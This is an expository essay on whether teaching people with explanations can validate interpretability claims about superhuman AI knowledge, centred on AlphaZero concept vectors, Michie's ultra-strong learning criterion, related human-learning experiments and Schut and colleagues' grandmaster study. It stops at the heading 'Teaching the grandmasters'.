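# Human Learning as a Test of Explanations of Superhuman Knowledge

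## Explaining what a program knows when no person knows it

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain what a trained neural network computes. Researchers usually check an explanation against something people already know. If they claim that one part of a network responds to beaks, they can show the network pictures of birds and see whether that part responds. This is harder when a program is better at its task than the people checking the explanation. Chess programs reached that point in the 1990s. If some of their strength comes from ideas that no player has ever had, no player can recognise an explanation of those ideas as correct just by reading it. One proposed solution is to teach people with the explanation and see whether they then play better. Researchers have tried this with AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind that learned chess by playing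 against itself.

### How AlphaZero chooses a move

Older chess programs judge a position by features that people wrote down. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, scored material, mobility, pawn structure, king safety and many other features, multiplied each score by a weight, and added up the results. Anyone could read the code to see how Stockfish scored king safety. AlphaZero has no such code. DeepMind gave it the rules of chess and no human games.

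One of AlphaZero's two parts is a neural network, a large mathematical function with parameters $\theta$, which are numbers that training adjusts. Given a position $s$, the network computes $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$. The first output, $\mathbf{p}$, gives each possible move a probability, as a first guess at which moves are worth examining. The second, $v$, forecasts the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

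The other part is a Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many imaginary continuations from the current position. At each step it favours moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to highly valued positions so far, and that the search has not yet tried often. Without that last condition, it would keep exploring the same line. AlphaZero then chooses its move based on how many times the search tried each move from the current position, so it may not play the move that the network initially rated highest.

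Training joins the two parts. The parameters start at random values, so the first games are close to random play. AlphaZero takes both sides, with the search choosing the moves, and each finished game supplies a result $z$ and, for every position, the search's own distribution over moves, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. Training then adjusts the parameters to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\|\theta\|^2.$$

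The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the game's result. The second penalises a first guess that differs from the search's output, and the third keeps the parameters small. The search improves on the network's guess, training moves the guess towards the search's output, and the next search starts from a better guess. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, and the fully trained version played 100 games against it without losing any.

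AlphaZero did so while examining about 80,000 positions a second, against Stockfish's 70 million. Silver and colleagues attribute the difference to the network, which directs the search to the most promising lines. Something in the network apparently replaces a great deal of calculation. But no person can examine anywhere near 80,000 positions a second, so we can't tell from the comparison with Stockfish how much of AlphaZero's advantage over people is knowledge and how much is speed. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, list three possible sources of superhuman play: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning over what people already know, and knowledge that people lack. They set the first aside and call the other two superhuman knowledge. Superhuman knowledge, then, is knowledge that a program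 uses to outperform the best people and that no person yet has.

### Activations and directions

If AlphaZero has knowledge of this sort, some of it should be in its network, which processes each position in layers. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) describes the network's structure. The input is a long list of numbers that encodes the board, the preceding positions and details such as castling rights. The list passes through twenty blocks in sequence, and each block computes a correction and adds it to the list. Two short branches at the end convert the final list into $\mathbf{p}$ and $v$. The numbers between the input and the outputs are the network's activations. One late layer that Schut and colleagues studied has 16,384 activations for every position, with no labels to show what they represent.

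Researchers treat such a list as a set of coordinates, so each chess position becomes a point in a space with 16,384 dimensions, called the activation space of that layer. Much interpretability work is based on the idea that a concept may correspond to a direction in this space. A direction is also a list of numbers, one per activation. To measure how strongly a position shows the concept, researchers multiply each activation by the matching number and add up the products. For example, in an invented layer with only two activations and a concept direction of (0.6, 0.8), a position with activations (5, 0) scores 3 and a position with activations (3, 4) scores 5. The second position shows more of the concept even though its first activation is lower. A concept vector is a direction that researchers take to represent one concept.

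Schut and colleagues assume that concepts are directions. They call this a strong assumption and defend it by pointing out that simple linear methods have recovered a wide range of concepts from many different networks. They accept that they may miss concepts that a network encodes in some other way. Some networks do have such concepts. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version of the assumption, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. They cite language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle as evidence against the strong version. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes the strong version as almost certainly false for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, but says that directions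 approximate some features well. AlphaZero is a different type of network, so neither the successes nor the failures in language models settle whether its concepts are directions. Lee and colleagues also argue that a claim of this kind only has a definite meaning for a particular model, layer, feature and set of data.

In one of their examples, researchers trained a network on records of Othello games, then looked for directions that would distinguish black stones from white ones. Accuracy was only 62 to 75 percent. When they looked instead for the difference between "my" stones and "your" stones, accuracy in one of the middle layers rose to 99 percent. The network had encoded the board along directions, but under a description the researchers had not tried at first. There are a limited number of ways to describe stones on a board, but researchers have no set of descriptions to try for a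 concept that no person holds. This is a good reason to search for concept vectors without starting from human descriptions, as Schut and colleagues did. The drawback is that such a search returns a list of numbers without a name for the concept.

### What machines know and people do not

Schut and colleagues picture human knowledge (H) and machine knowledge (M) as two overlapping circles. The overlap, M∩H, is what both know, and H−M is what only people know. They target M−H, what only machines know.

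"Know" is a loose word here, and its meaning has shifted a little. An earlier preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), described the circles as representational spaces and used that term interchangeably with knowledge. The 2025 version refers to concepts, knowledge and the capabilities they make possible. The difference matters because a network may contain a pattern of activations that has no effect on the moves it chooses, and it would be odd to count that pattern as something the program knows about chess.

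The standard example of M−H comes from Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, played a match against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. In the second game, AlphaGo played a move, move 37, that most professionals would not have considered. Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo won that game and won the match by four games to one.

Move 37 is a good but imperfect example of M−H. Google gave the same odds, 1 in 10,000, for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which won him that game. A person can evidently find a move that rare, so rarity alone does not place an idea in M−H. Move 37 was also a single application of a concept rather than the concept itself. A general understanding of when such a move works may have belonged to M−H in 2016. Players have studied the move ever since, so part of whatever understanding lay behind it may now be in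 the overlap between M and H.

The two programs also trained differently. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page, AlphaGo first learned from thousands of expert games and then played against itself. McGrath and colleagues found many familiar human concepts in AlphaZero's network, even though it never saw a human game. What AlphaZero knows therefore seems to overlap heavily with H, so anyone who searches it for new concepts will also find many old ones, some of them hard to recognise.

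### Why the usual check fails

Suppose someone claims that a certain direction in AlphaZero's activation space represents king safety, the degree to which a king is sheltered from attack. Strong players broadly agree about which kings are safe, and chess programmers have turned that judgement into a function that assigns any position a number. The usual way to check the claim is to score thousands of positions with the function, measure the same positions along the proposed direction, and see whether the two sets of numbers rise and fall together. If they do not, the claim is doubtful. McGrath and colleagues tested for human concepts in roughly this way.

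The researcher has nothing to compare a concept in M−H against, because nobody has written the function or labelled the positions, and no grandmaster can say which positions show the concept.

Asking strong players whether an explanation makes sense may be worse than having no check. Players can judge an explanation only by what they know, so they will tend to approve of one that restates king safety or piece activity in new words, and to distrust an accurate account of something unfamiliar. Schut and colleagues complain that interpretability research has tried to "shoehorn" M into the overlap, and judging explanations by plausibility would reward that. They also point out that any description of a new concept in ordinary language will resemble existing concepts, because the words already have their old meanings. Their own method produces concept vectors and example positions that fit them,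 with no written description.

In chess, people can check a surprising move from AlphaZero without relying on a human authority, by playing the position out or analysing it with another strong program. Such clear results are one reason Schut and colleagues chose chess over science or medicine. But showing that a move is good provides very little evidence that the explanation for it is correct, since a good move can be given a false explanation.

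### Useful, learnable, true

When people call an explanation good they may be making any of three claims, and the claims are easy to run together.

The weakest claim about an explanation is that it is useful, meaning that people perform better while they have it in front of them. A printout of AlphaZero's preferred continuations would help almost anyone during a game, but they might play no better once it was taken away. A stronger claim is that people can learn from the explanation, so that they later do better without it on problems they have not seen before. A different kind of claim is that the explanation is true of what the program computes, such as what AlphaZero computes when it picks a move. This property is usually called faithfulness, and it does not depend on whether anyone reads the explanation.

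An explanation can help a person play better without describing how the program works. Suppose a beginner asks why AlphaZero avoids giving up its queen for a knight, and is told that a queen is worth nine pawns and a knight three. The beginner will play better whether or not AlphaZero counts points. McGrath and colleagues had to measure the network to find that the piece values that best predict its evaluations are close to the conventional ones. Even their result shows only that counting points predicts the network's output fairly well, and the network could produce that output in some quite different way. Conversely, a complete list of AlphaZero's parameters, with the arithmetic that connects them, would be a completely faithful account of the network, but no chess player would learn anything from it.

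Schut and colleagues hypothesise that M−H "exists and can be taught to humans". The first claim is about AlphaZero and the second is about people. Teaching is not their only support for the first claim, since they derive their concept vectors from AlphaZero's own activations and offer separate evidence that its games contain something human games lack. But they say that they validate the hypothesis as a whole by teaching new concepts to four grandmasters. Their working definition of a concept also ties knowledge to teaching. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, and they take the sign of knowledge to be that it can be transferred to another agent, human or machine, to help that agent solve a task. Under this definition, usefulness and learnability are nearly the same, and faithfulness is not required.

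Under the learnability criterion, an explanation of superhuman knowledge counts as validated if people taught with it do better on new problems. The criterion is attractive because it requires only people willing to study and a supply of new problems with reliable answers, not labels or an expert who already has the concept. If those people do improve, which of the three claims does their improvement support?

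## What it means for people to learn from an explanation

Donald Michie, a British computer scientist who worked on game-playing programs in Edinburgh, proposed a version of the learnability criterion almost thirty years before AlphaZero. In *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning* (1982), he defined machine learning as a change to stored information that makes a machine's output more accurate, larger in amount, cheaper or faster. He treated intelligibility to the user as a further goal, and in 1988 he built that goal into a three-grade scale.

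### Michie's three grades

Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, describe three levels of machine learning. A weak learner makes better predictions as it receives more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbolic form, such as rules a person can read. An ultra-strong learner does both, and people who learn its hypothesis perform better than people who study the training data alone.

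Michie had good reason to ask for more than readable rules. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) describes early programs that learned chess endgames as decision trees, which are branching series of questions about a position. Anyone could inspect every branch, but the trees were so complex that chess experts had difficulty understanding them.

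*Learning to Play* (2026), which puts AlphaGo in the weak grade, describes ultra-strong AI as AI that can teach its hypothesis to a human, and leaves out the comparison with people who study the data alone. By that description, any improvement after a lesson might be enough. Michie's version, which includes the comparison, is harder to satisfy because people who look through a hundred well-chosen chess positions with the best moves marked will probably learn something without any explanation.

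AlphaZero does not fit this scale well. Schut and colleagues found concept vectors in it and matched them with prototypes, which are example positions with solutions. Neither the vectors nor the prototypes are hypotheses in symbolic form, so AlphaZero would miss the strong grade even if people learned a great deal from the prototypes. The learnability criterion keeps Michie's condition about teaching but drops his condition about symbolic form. The omission has a drawback, because with a written rule, anyone can compare what people studied with what the program runs.

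### Measuring the effect

Muggleton and colleagues turned Michie's idea into something researchers could measure, and Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, give a more general version. It starts with a task that has right answers, a set of examples, and a program $M$ that has learned from those examples. Researchers draw two separate groups of people at random from the same population. One group briefly studies the examples, and the other briefly studies the program's output. Both groups then put the material away and answer new questions drawn at random from the same domain. If $\tau_h$ is the mean score of the people who studied examples and $\tau_{ex}$ the mean score of the people who studied the explanation, the effect of the explanation is

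$$E_{ex} = \tau_{ex} - \tau_h.$$

For example, if people who studied examples averaged 50 percent and people who studied the explanation averaged 65 percent, the effect would be 15 percentage points. An effect of zero means the explanation helped no more than the examples did. The effect can also be negative. Ai and colleagues (2020) found that some explanations left learners worse off, and they traced the harm to explanations outside people's cognitive window.

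Testing people on new questions prevents them from succeeding by memory. Taking the material away during the test separates what they learned from what they can do with help. The score is an average over a particular population, so an explanation could have a large effect on grandmasters and none on beginners. Ai, Langer and colleagues call a positive effect a necessary condition for ultra-strong learning. They also ask for statistical tests, since two random groups will rarely have exactly the same average.

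The formula has no term for how $M$ works. It includes the program's output only as something for people to read. If someone who had never seen the program wrote an equally instructive text by guesswork, that text would have the same effect.

### Learning a rule from a logic program

Muggleton and colleagues then tested whether a real system could meet Michie's criterion. They used inductive logic programming, a type of machine learning that produces logical rules instead of a network of numbers. Their system, Metagol, learned the relation "grandparent", which the researchers disguised as a made-up chemistry problem so that nobody could use their knowledge of families. Metagol produced four rules. In family terms, X is a grandparent of Y if X is the father of Y's father, the father of Y's mother, the mother of Y's father or the mother of Y's mother.

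The participants were 43 cognitive science undergraduates at the University of Osnabrück with a good background in logic and in Prolog, the programming language the rules were written in. The researchers randomly assigned 22 of them to start with examples only. These students tried to write down the rule themselves and then answered seven questions. Next they saw Metagol's rules and answered seven more questions of the same kind. The other 21 did an unrelated task instead, then saw Metagol's rules and answered only the second set of questions.

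Only one of the 22 students worked out the correct rule from the examples. The researchers left that student, who got full marks on both tests, out of the averages. The remaining 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 before they saw Metagol's rules and 5.24 afterwards. The students who went straight to the rules averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different from 5.24.

The formula compares different people, so the relevant difference is 4.33 minus 1.76, or about 2.6 questions out of seven. The rise from 1.76 to 5.24 is larger, but the students had already practised on one set of questions before they reached the other. Including the excluded student raises the examples-only average to about 2.0, and the difference is still large.

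I would expect some of that difference to come from the way the test worked.

Five of the seven questions asked whether the relation held between two given objects, so a student who guessed at all five would get 2.5 right on average. The mean of 1.76 with only the examples is lower, which suggests that some students declined to answer. It is also unclear whether the rules stayed on the screen during the test. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, the page with the first question showed the definition again, and the account of the chemistry experiment mentions no step that removed the rules. If they did stay, the students showed that they could apply a rule in front of them, which makes the rule useful but does not show that they had learned it.

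The rules that the students read were Metagol's program itself, so the explanation was necessarily faithful to the program. An explanation of AlphaZero is not guaranteed to be faithful in this way.

### Explanations written by language models

Most people cannot read Prolog, and an expert has to translate the rules into plain English for each new subject. Ai, Langer and colleagues tried to automate the translation with language models. They wanted to teach a strategy called active learning, which means choosing the test or example that will be most informative. Participants saw a diagram of an electrical circuit with exactly one faulty gate and chose which test to run first. The best test divides the possible fault locations as evenly as possible. If $p$ is the share of locations on the smaller side of the division, the expected information from the test is

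$$H_b(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

With eight possible locations, a test that divides them four and four scores 1, and a test that divides them one and seven scores about 0.54. The researchers scored each answer this way, then rescaled the scores so that the best available test always got 1.

A logic-learning system called Hopper learned the strategy as five short programs. Language models specialised in code described the programs in English, another model combined the descriptions into an explanation, and three models rated the results. The researchers then read the top-rated quarter and chose explanations that were technically correct. They could not rely on the ratings for this because some highly rated explanations for one task ignored the circuit's structure, which the researchers considered a critical error.

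They recruited 150 people online and analysed the results of 144. Of these, 40 practised with feedback but no explanation, 62 practised with feedback and the language models' explanations, and 42 received short explanations written by experts. Everyone then answered five questions about circuits, five about finding a blockage in a system of water pipes, and five about finding a number in an ordered list. The same strategy works for all three kinds of problem.

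In their preregistered analysis, the researchers found no significant difference between the groups on circuits (p = 0.32), water pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41), so even the experts' explanations showed no overall benefit. They found a benefit only when they looked separately at the 56 people who had done best on their first trial. On circuits, the experts' explanations helped these people more than practice alone (p = 0.046) and more than the language models' explanations (p = 0.038). This result is better treated as a reason to run another study than as a reliable finding, because the groups averaged fewer than twenty people and there were several ways to divide the participants.

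The lack of a significant difference does not prove that the language models' explanations were worthless, because a study with groups of 40 and 62 can easily miss a small effect. The models also dated from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may write better lessons. But the study does give reason to doubt that ratings show how well an explanation teaches. In two other subjects, the judges preferred the automated explanations to templates that earlier researchers had used to teach people successfully. Ai and colleagues suggest that the experts' explanations were brief and focused on the main decision rule, while the automated ones were wordy, and the judges did not mark them down for this.

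The trial also shows why an explanation's failure to help people is poor evidence that it is inaccurate. The researchers had checked these explanations for technical errors before anyone studied them. A correct explanation might not help because it was too long, or because people could work out the strategy just as well from practice.

### The case for testing explanations on people

If ratings are a poor guide to what people will learn, researchers have to test learning directly. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026), a survey of systems that automate scientific research, makes a general case for doing so. King argues that a hypothesis its developer calls interpretable is comprehensible only if people can use it correctly, and that Michie's criterion makes this an empirical question. The strongest test would be whether scientists who learned from a system could solve problems,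 predict observations or design experiments that were beyond them before. Without explanations they can learn from, scientists would have to accept a machine's discoveries on its authority.

King also thinks that successful teaching would be important evidence that a system had found more than an uninterpretable correlation. This is plausible because people cannot keep thousands of numerical weights in their heads. If they can apply a machine's discovery to new cases, some fairly compact version of it must exist. But the machine itself may use a different version. King says separately that explanations must be faithful to the evidence and reasoning behind a result, because language models can give persuasive accounts that do not reflect how they reached their conclusions. An explanation that improves people's performance is not necessarily faithful in this sense.

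### Which answers count as correct

Before reporting that people improved, researchers must decide how to mark their answers. One standard is the truth, which Muggleton and colleagues could use because they had constructed the chemistry problem and knew which answers were right. In chess, people know the exact truth only for positions with few pieces, where computers have worked out every continuation. For most other positions, researchers have to rely on the judgement of a strong program instead.

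Another standard is agreement with the program's choice. Suppose AlphaZero mistakenly plays the second-best move in some position. A learner who has picked up AlphaZero's way of judging such positions should tend to make the same mistake. That move would count as wrong by the standard of truth but right by the standard of agreement. Positions like this are especially informative about what the learner has acquired, because when AlphaZero plays the best move, a strong player may find it for quite different reasons.

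Some concepts have no independent truth against which to check a person's understanding. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary, for example a word for the model's own notion of a good answer. A person has learned that word correctly only if their understanding of it agrees with the model's.

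Researchers can also ask people to state the rule. In their earlier experiment, Muggleton and colleagues gave 78 students Prolog definitions of four family relations under meaningless labels. The students answered seven questions about each relation and tried to name it. For "grandparent", the 50 students who gave a correct name averaged 6.56 out of 7, but the 23 who gave an incorrect name still averaged 5.04. Some of the incorrect names were too narrow, such as "grandfather", which leads to the right answer whenever the older person is a man. The students could also work through the definition step by step without recognising the relation. For "ancestor", whose definition refers to itself, students who gave an incorrect name scored much lower, averaging 3.08 against 5.75 for those who gave a correct one.

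People can therefore score well without stating the rule correctly. Conversely, they may learn something and be unable to say what it is. Ai and colleagues (2020) cite psychological research on skills that people acquire through practice but cannot put into words. Much of a grandmaster's judgement may be like that. Researchers who require a stated rule will fail some people who have learned the concept, but without one they have to infer what people learned from their answers alone.

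### Extending human knowledge and understanding the program

The right standard for an explanation depends on why people want it. Chess players may simply want to play better, and scientists to make better predictions. They use a program as a source of ideas, so the standard that matters is whether those ideas are true.

A lesson can serve this aim well even if it misdescribes the program. A teacher could replace Metagol's four rules with "a parent of a parent", which is shorter, easier to remember and correct in every case. Metagol's program checks four separate combinations of father and mother and never uses the category of parent, but a student can classify new cases just as well without knowing this. Similarly, if AlphaZero's games gave grandmasters an idea that helped them win more games, chess would benefit even if AlphaZero's network computed nothing like that idea. It would be unreasonable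 to demand that such a lesson be faithful to the network, provided that nobody presented it as an account of the network.

Someone who wants to understand the program needs more, because they may want to predict what it will do in unfamiliar situations, including where it will go wrong. If an engineer deletes Metagol's rule about the mother of a mother, the program will fail to recognise maternal grandmothers but handle every other case as before. A student who learned "a parent of a parent" has no reason to expect that failure, even though that definition matched the intact program perfectly.

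Kim and colleagues argue that a person's mental model of a machine is valuable for more than performance on a task, because without one, people will fall behind in understanding increasingly powerful systems. They propose that language models should teach people through conversation, adapting to what each person already knows. In one hypothetical example, a version of AlphaZero discusses chess with a player and sets puzzles at the edge of the player's ability. They consider this approach particularly useful for teaching superhuman knowledge. For safety-critical work, where a model might be deceptive, they say that studying the model's internals directly may be more suitable, since a conversation could miss important behaviour.

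### From human improvement to the program's concept

An improvement in people's play is direct evidence that a lesson extended their knowledge. To treat it as evidence about the program, one needs a longer argument:

1. People did better on new problems after they studied the explanation.
2. This explanation produced the gain.
3. What people acquired is the concept that the explanation picks out.
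4. The program itself uses that concept.

Therefore, the explanation captured the program's concept.

Schut and colleagues also have evidence from AlphaZero's activations, so their case does not depend on this argument alone. King treats faithfulness as a further requirement, and the measured effect $E_{ex}$ concerns only whether people improved and whether the explanation caused the improvement. But anyone who takes better human play as confirmation that an explanation is right about AlphaZero needs all four premises.

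These claims are easiest to accept in the chemistry experiment. The students did better, and the rules are the most likely cause of most of the gain. The rules were explicit, so students who applied them correctly were applying the intended concept. Metagol's program used the same concept because the rules were the program. With AlphaZero, people study example positions instead of a written rule, and they have no program text to compare with their new idea.

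The last premise, that the program uses the concept, is the only one about the program, so human learning can support the conclusion only by making that premise more likely. It might do that, since most directions in AlphaZero's activation space presumably correspond to nothing that would help a grandmaster. But the more easily grandmasters improve without the right direction, the weaker this support is. If they would gain as much from almost any collection of AlphaZero's solutions, their improvement is very weak evidence that the chosen direction represents a concept AlphaZero uses.

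## The study in which grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues wanted to teach grandmasters ideas that AlphaZero had learned and people had not. They had to choose a few dozen chess positions from an enormous supply without knowing what the positions should illustrate. They searched AlphaZero's network for concept vectors, discarded those that a weaker program could not learn from, and then those that human games already seemed to contain. They gave four grandmasters puzzles based on the remaining concepts. The 2025 version, in *PNAS*, explains the reasoning more fully, while the 2023 preprint gives more detail on how the researchers marked the answers and describes a concept that one grandmaster failed to learn.

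### Choosing where to search

Schut and colleagues looked for positions that AlphaZero had learned to handle only late in its training, to avoid collecting ideas that strong players already have. They compared two versions of the program that were 75 Elo points apart, a gap at which the stronger player should score about 61 percent of the available points. They kept the positions from AlphaZero's games where the two versions' networks preferred different moves. An idea that a very strong version still lacked is probably not elementary, though people may have long known it.

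To decide which layers of the network to search, they ran positions from grandmaster games and from AlphaZero's own games through it and calculated the rank of each set of activations, which is the number of independent directions the set contains. Two activations that always rise and fall in proportion count as one direction. In layer 19, the rank was 7,857 for human games and 8,269 for AlphaZero's. In layer 23, which helps to produce the move probabilities, it was 6,544 for human games and 6,771 for AlphaZero's. The raw board encodings had nearly equal ranks (730 for human games and 728 for AlphaZero's), so a greater variety of positions on the board does not seem to explain the difference.

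Schut and colleagues treat rank as an informal proxy for the number of concepts, and take the gap in rank as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games lack. This evidence is fairly weak, because the gap in layer 19 is about 5 percent and many of the extra directions may have nothing to do with good play. The gap did give the researchers a reason to focus on layers 19 and 23.

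### Finding a concept vector

Schut and colleagues were more interested in what they call dynamic concepts, which appear over a sequence of moves and give a player a reason to follow a plan, than in concepts like king safety, which a player can judge from a single position. AlphaZero's search provides such sequences from any starting position. It produces a preferred line of play, with moves for both sides, and many other lines that it explored but rated lower or visited less often.

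AlphaZero might choose a line because it increases something desirable, such as piece activity, or because it avoids something undesirable, such as losing a piece. When two lines are about equally good, the choice between them is arbitrary and comparing them would reveal very little, so the researchers ignored pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts.

Suppose the chosen line increases some concept. Let $z^+_t$ be the activations of a layer after $t$ moves along the chosen line, $z^-_t$ the activations after $t$ moves along a rejected line, and $v$ the concept vector that the researchers want to find. They solve

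$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^{\top} z^+_t \geq v^{\top} z^-_t \quad \text{for all } t \leq T,$$

where $T$ is the length of the line. The product $v^{\top} z$ measures how strongly a position shows the concept. Each constraint therefore applies to one depth, and requires the position on the chosen line to show at least as much of the concept as the position on the rejected line. A direction that separates the two lines only at one moment, for example just after a capture, will fail at some other depth. For a concept that the chosen line avoids, the researchers reverse the inequality. For a concept that matters only to the player whose plan it is, they apply the constraint at every second position.

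The L1 norm, $\|v\|_1$, is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in $v$. Many vectors satisfy the constraints, and the one with the smallest L1 norm tends to be mostly zeros. This fits the researchers' definition of a concept as a *unit* of knowledge, with irrelevant information removed.

A vector of zeros solves the formula as written, because it satisfies every constraint and has the smallest possible norm. A working version must exclude this useless solution, for example by requiring the chosen line to score higher by at least 1.

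Under that requirement, suppose a layer has only two activations. At the first depth, the activations on the chosen line exceed those on the rejected line by (2, 1), and at the second depth by (4, 1). The vector (0.5, 0) gives differences of 1 and 2, so it meets both requirements, and its L1 norm is 0.5. The vector (0.2, 0.6) also meets them, with differences of 1 and 1.4, but its norm is 0.8. The minimisation therefore selects (0.5, 0), which gives the second activation no weight even though it was also higher on the chosen line at both depths. Suppose another rejected line is then added, for which the difference is (−1, 1). The vector (0.5, 0) gives −0.5 and fails. The vector with the smallest norm that meets all three requirements is (0, 1), so one extra comparison has changed the activation that represents the concept from the first to the second.

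Schut and colleagues add many such comparisons. Besides rejected lines that start from the original position, they use lines that leave the chosen line one move later, two moves later and so on. If $j$ is the point where a rejected line starts, the full set of constraints is

$$v^{\top} z^+_t \geq v^{\top} z^-_{t,j} \quad \text{for all } t \leq T,\; j \leq \tilde{T}.$$

They generally set $\tilde{T} = T - 5$, so that even the last rejected line is several moves deep. The additional constraints leave fewer possible vectors, which the researchers hope will reduce noise and make it less likely that one vector mixes several concepts.

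Even so, a vector found this way may not represent a concept. With 16,384 activations to combine, some direction will usually separate one chosen line from a handful of rejected lines, even if no general idea lies behind AlphaZero's choice. Schut and colleagues accept that some of their vectors represent concepts people already know, and that others apply only to a single position. In tests on concepts with human labels, their method could recover good vectors from little data. This is a reason to trust the method when there is a concept to find, but it does not show which of the unlabelled vectors represent concepts.

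### From a vector to a set of puzzles

A list of thousands of numbers is no use to a chess player, so the researchers needed prototypes. They ran AlphaZero's search on a large set of positions and compared the chosen line with a rejected line in each. A position qualified as a prototype if the concept vector satisfied the same inequalities there, meaning that the chosen line scored at least as high along the vector as the rejected line at every depth. The prototypes for one concept might look quite different on the board.

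In one prototype, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack a weakened Black king. Most players would capture on h5 with a rook and try to break through. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1, on its own back row, and starts regrouping its pieces on the other side of the board. This takes pressure off the Black king and gives Black time to organise a defence, but Schut and colleagues say it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. They roughly describe the concept as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" and warn that any label for it will oversimplify.

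### Testing the concepts on a machine student

The first filter was for what Schut and colleagues call teachability. They tried each concept on a machine student and kept it only if the student could learn from the prototypes. A few prototypes would not be enough to teach a program chess from nothing, so they used earlier versions of AlphaZero, saved during its training. They wanted a student that could play chess but did not yet have the concept. As an estimate of how much of the concept a student had, they used its agreement with the finished AlphaZero, the teacher:

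$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \mathbb{1}\left[\arg\max \pi_s(x) = \arg\max \pi_t(x)\right].$$

Here $X$ is a set of test prototypes, and $\pi_s(x)$ and $\pi_t(x)$ are the probabilities that the student's and teacher's networks give to the moves in position $x$. The overlap is the share of positions in which both networks give the highest probability to the same move. The researchers chose the latest saved version with an overlap below 0.2. With 50 test prototypes, a qualifying version would agree with the teacher on at most nine.

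They split the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set. On the training set, they adjusted the student to reduce

$$\sum_{x} \sum_{a} \pi_t(a \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_t(a \mid x)}{\pi_s(a \mid x)},$$

where $a$ runs over the possible moves. This sum is zero if the student gives every move the same probability as the teacher does, and it grows when the student gives a low probability to a move the teacher favours. They then measured the overlap again on the test prototypes, which the student had not trained on. The concept vector's only role in these lessons was to determine which positions the student trained on.

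A weak player will probably improve after almost any lessons from a much stronger one, so the researchers included a control arm in which students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They chose these over positions from human games because AlphaZero plays better and its games are closer to what its network normally trains on. They then tested both kinds of student on unseen prototypes of the concept and on random positions.

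For the concepts whose results are plotted in the paper, the student was AlphaZero after 16,000 training iterations. Training on prototypes improved its play on new prototypes significantly more than training on random positions did. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, the student performed as well on the concept as AlphaZero would have after 10,000 to 250,000 iterations of self-play.

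With the student chosen in this way, the filter removed 97.6 percent of the concepts. This is reassuring in one respect, because it suggests that satisfying the inequalities is usually not enough for a vector to pass.

The students trained on prototypes also did better on *random* positions than the students trained on random positions. If the prototypes had taught a narrow idea, most of the benefit should appear in positions that call for that idea. The concept may be broad enough to help in many random positions too. Or the method for selecting prototypes may favour positions that are instructive for general reasons, such as a large difference between a good plan and a bad one, and a student could learn from those without acquiring the concept that links them. Training students on one concept's prototypes and testing them on another's would help separate these possibilities.

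The machine student also learned from slightly different answers than the grandmasters later did. The student had to match the move that the teacher's network rated highest without any search. The grandmasters studied lines from AlphaZero's search and had to match the move it selected, which is not always the one the network rates highest.

### Filtering for novelty

A concept can be teachable and still be old. For the second filter, Schut and colleagues compared each concept vector with the activations from human games and from AlphaZero's games. They extracted a set of basis vectors from each collection, which are directions that can be added together in different amounts to reproduce its activations. They then tried to reconstruct the concept vector from the first $k$ human basis vectors, $u^h_i$, and from the first $k$ AlphaZero basis vectors, $u^a_i$. The novelty score is

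$$\min_{\beta} \Big\| v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i u^h_i \Big\|^2 - \min_{\gamma} \Big\| v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i u^a_i \Big\|^2.$$

The first term is the error left after the best reconstruction from human games, and the second is the error left after the best reconstruction from AlphaZero's games. A positive score means that AlphaZero's games reconstruct the concept better. For example, if $k = 1$, the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8), the human basis vector is (1, 0) and the AlphaZero basis vector is (0, 1), then the human vector reproduces only the 0.6, leaving an error of $0.8^2 = 0.64$. The AlphaZero vector reproduces only the 0.8, leaving an error of $0.6^2 = 0.36$. The novelty score is $0.64 - 0.36 = 0.28$.

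The result may depend on $k$, so the researchers calculated the score for many values of $k$ and kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error for all of them. This removed 27.1 percent of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Together, the two filters would reduce 1,000 candidates to about 17.

The score is somewhat biased towards AlphaZero. The researchers found the vectors by searching AlphaZero's games, so activations from those games may well reconstruct them better than activations from human games. The researchers also ran the human games through AlphaZero's network, so the score compares two sets of positions as AlphaZero represents them. A grandmaster may know an idea that rarely appears in recorded games, perhaps because opponents avoid the positions where it works. A concept that passes the novelty filter is more likely to be new to people, but only players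 can say whether it is new to them, and even they may find it hard to tell.

### Teaching the grandmasters

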